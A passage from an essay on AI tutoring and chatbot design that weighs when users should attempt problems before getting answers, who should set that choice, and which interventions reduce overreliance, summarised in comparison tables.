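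Users don't always dislike an assistant that makes them work harder. Teachers in Sierra Leone said pupils rushed to their Guided Learning lessons, although the novelty of the devices may have helped. But the students in Balepur and colleagues' study preferred the agent that did more of the work, even though they understood less. People may accept extra effort more readily during a lesson than when they have a report to finish, and designers should expect complaints if they require it in both situations.

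Some people are also right to want only the answer. An accountant who has written lookup formulas for twenty years gains little from being asked what those formulas do. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps senior lawyers know enough to learn from a finished draft, while juniors see only a document that looks right. Experts can still miss errors, so there is more reason to let them skip the lesson than to let them skip checking the answer.

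### Who should decide how much help to give?

The choice should depend mainly on whether the person will need the skill without the assistant. If the accounts employee will have to repair payment formulas every month, including when the chatbot is down or wrong, she has good reason to practise. If she needs a chart for one presentation, she can take the finished chart and check the figures.

Suppose again that she has ten questions a week, worth 1 to 10 points, and that asking each one takes 1 point of time. She asks nine and gains 45 points. Now suppose the chatbot requires an attempt before every answer, which takes another 2 points of effort. The attempt gains her 5 points later on each of her three most valuable questions, which involve methods she will use again, but nothing later on the others. She doesn't count that later benefit when deciding what to ask.

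| When the chatbot asks for an attempt | Questions asked | Net gain now | Later benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 9 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Before every answer | 7 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| Only for methods she will use again | 9 | 39 | 15 | 54 |

Always requiring an attempt leaves her slightly worse off than never requiring one. The attempts teach her something, but she also puts effort into questions that teach her nothing useful and gives up on two small ones. Requiring an attempt only where she needs the skill is the best option, but somebody has to identify those questions.

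An adult should normally control how much teaching she gets, because she usually knows best whether she wants to learn and how much time she has. But she may underestimate what practice will save her next month, as some geometry pupils may have done. Choosing a setting at the start of the week might work better than choosing one ten minutes before a deadline, as long as she can still get an answer in an emergency.

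During a course, the teacher has a stronger claim to decide how much help the AI gives, because the teacher knows which skills later lessons depend on. In a mathematics lesson, pupils might get hints about the method but full answers about how to use the software. To see what pupils have learned, the teacher can require some work without AI instead of reading every private question. The teacher has less control outside class, where an AI tutor that pupils are willing to use may do more good than a stricter one they avoid.

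An employer has the best reason to insist on checking, because it bears most of the loss from a wrong payment. It could require proof that a formula gives the correct total on last month's lists before anyone uses it. It should be more cautious about monitoring who asks the chatbot for help. In Almog's study, workers relied less on AI when an evaluator could see their reliance, but they became no better at spotting its mistakes. A shared workspace could make it easier to ask colleagues for feedback, but people should still be able to ask small questions in private.

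Many people never change the default setting, so the developers' choice of default matters. Developers can't tell from one request whether a person is a pupil, a new employee or an expert, so permanently locking the setting would be wrong for many users. A chatbot could instead show "give me a hint" and "give me the answer" beside its reply, both equally easy to select. For a high-stakes action such as sending a payment, the default could be to require a check, even if the person didn't ask to be taught.

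The right design also depends on the problem it needs to solve and on what it asks of the user.

| Design | Problem addressed | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's attempt first | Asking before getting any practice | Explaining their reasoning before getting code kept novice programmers from copying passively | Beginners may have nothing to try |
| Hints that end in an answer | Copying instead of practising | Bastani and colleagues' guided tutor avoided the open chatbot's harm to exam scores | Takes longer, and people can rush to the end |
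| A delay or a decision before the AI's answer | Accepting wrong recommendations | Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance with cognitive forcing | Frustration |
| Prompts about assumptions | Missing errors in a plausible plan | Ghosh and colleagues found fewer missed errors than with "what if" prompts, but no clear gain over no prompt | An extra step that may not help |
| Sources and statements of doubt | Not knowing which answers to check | Kim and colleagues found that clickable sources helped people reject wrong answers | People seldom open sources and may ignore constant warnings |
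| A display of similarity to AI text | Not noticing the AI's influence | Four students found Welzel and Vincent's interface useful for reflection | Can reward rewording without catching errors |
| Lessons on asking for help | Requests for solutions instead of explanations | Valle Torre and colleagues saw fewer executive requests, but no clear rise in grades | Teaching time, and embarrassment if others review the requests |
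| Help that fades | Continuing to depend on help after learning the skill | Little direct evidence with chatbots | Mistaken estimates of skill, and a record of the user's weaknesses |
| Study modes | Getting finished answers by default | Google and Fab AI found a gain over standard lessons, with teachers leading | Easy to leave, and slower when the user needs only an answer |
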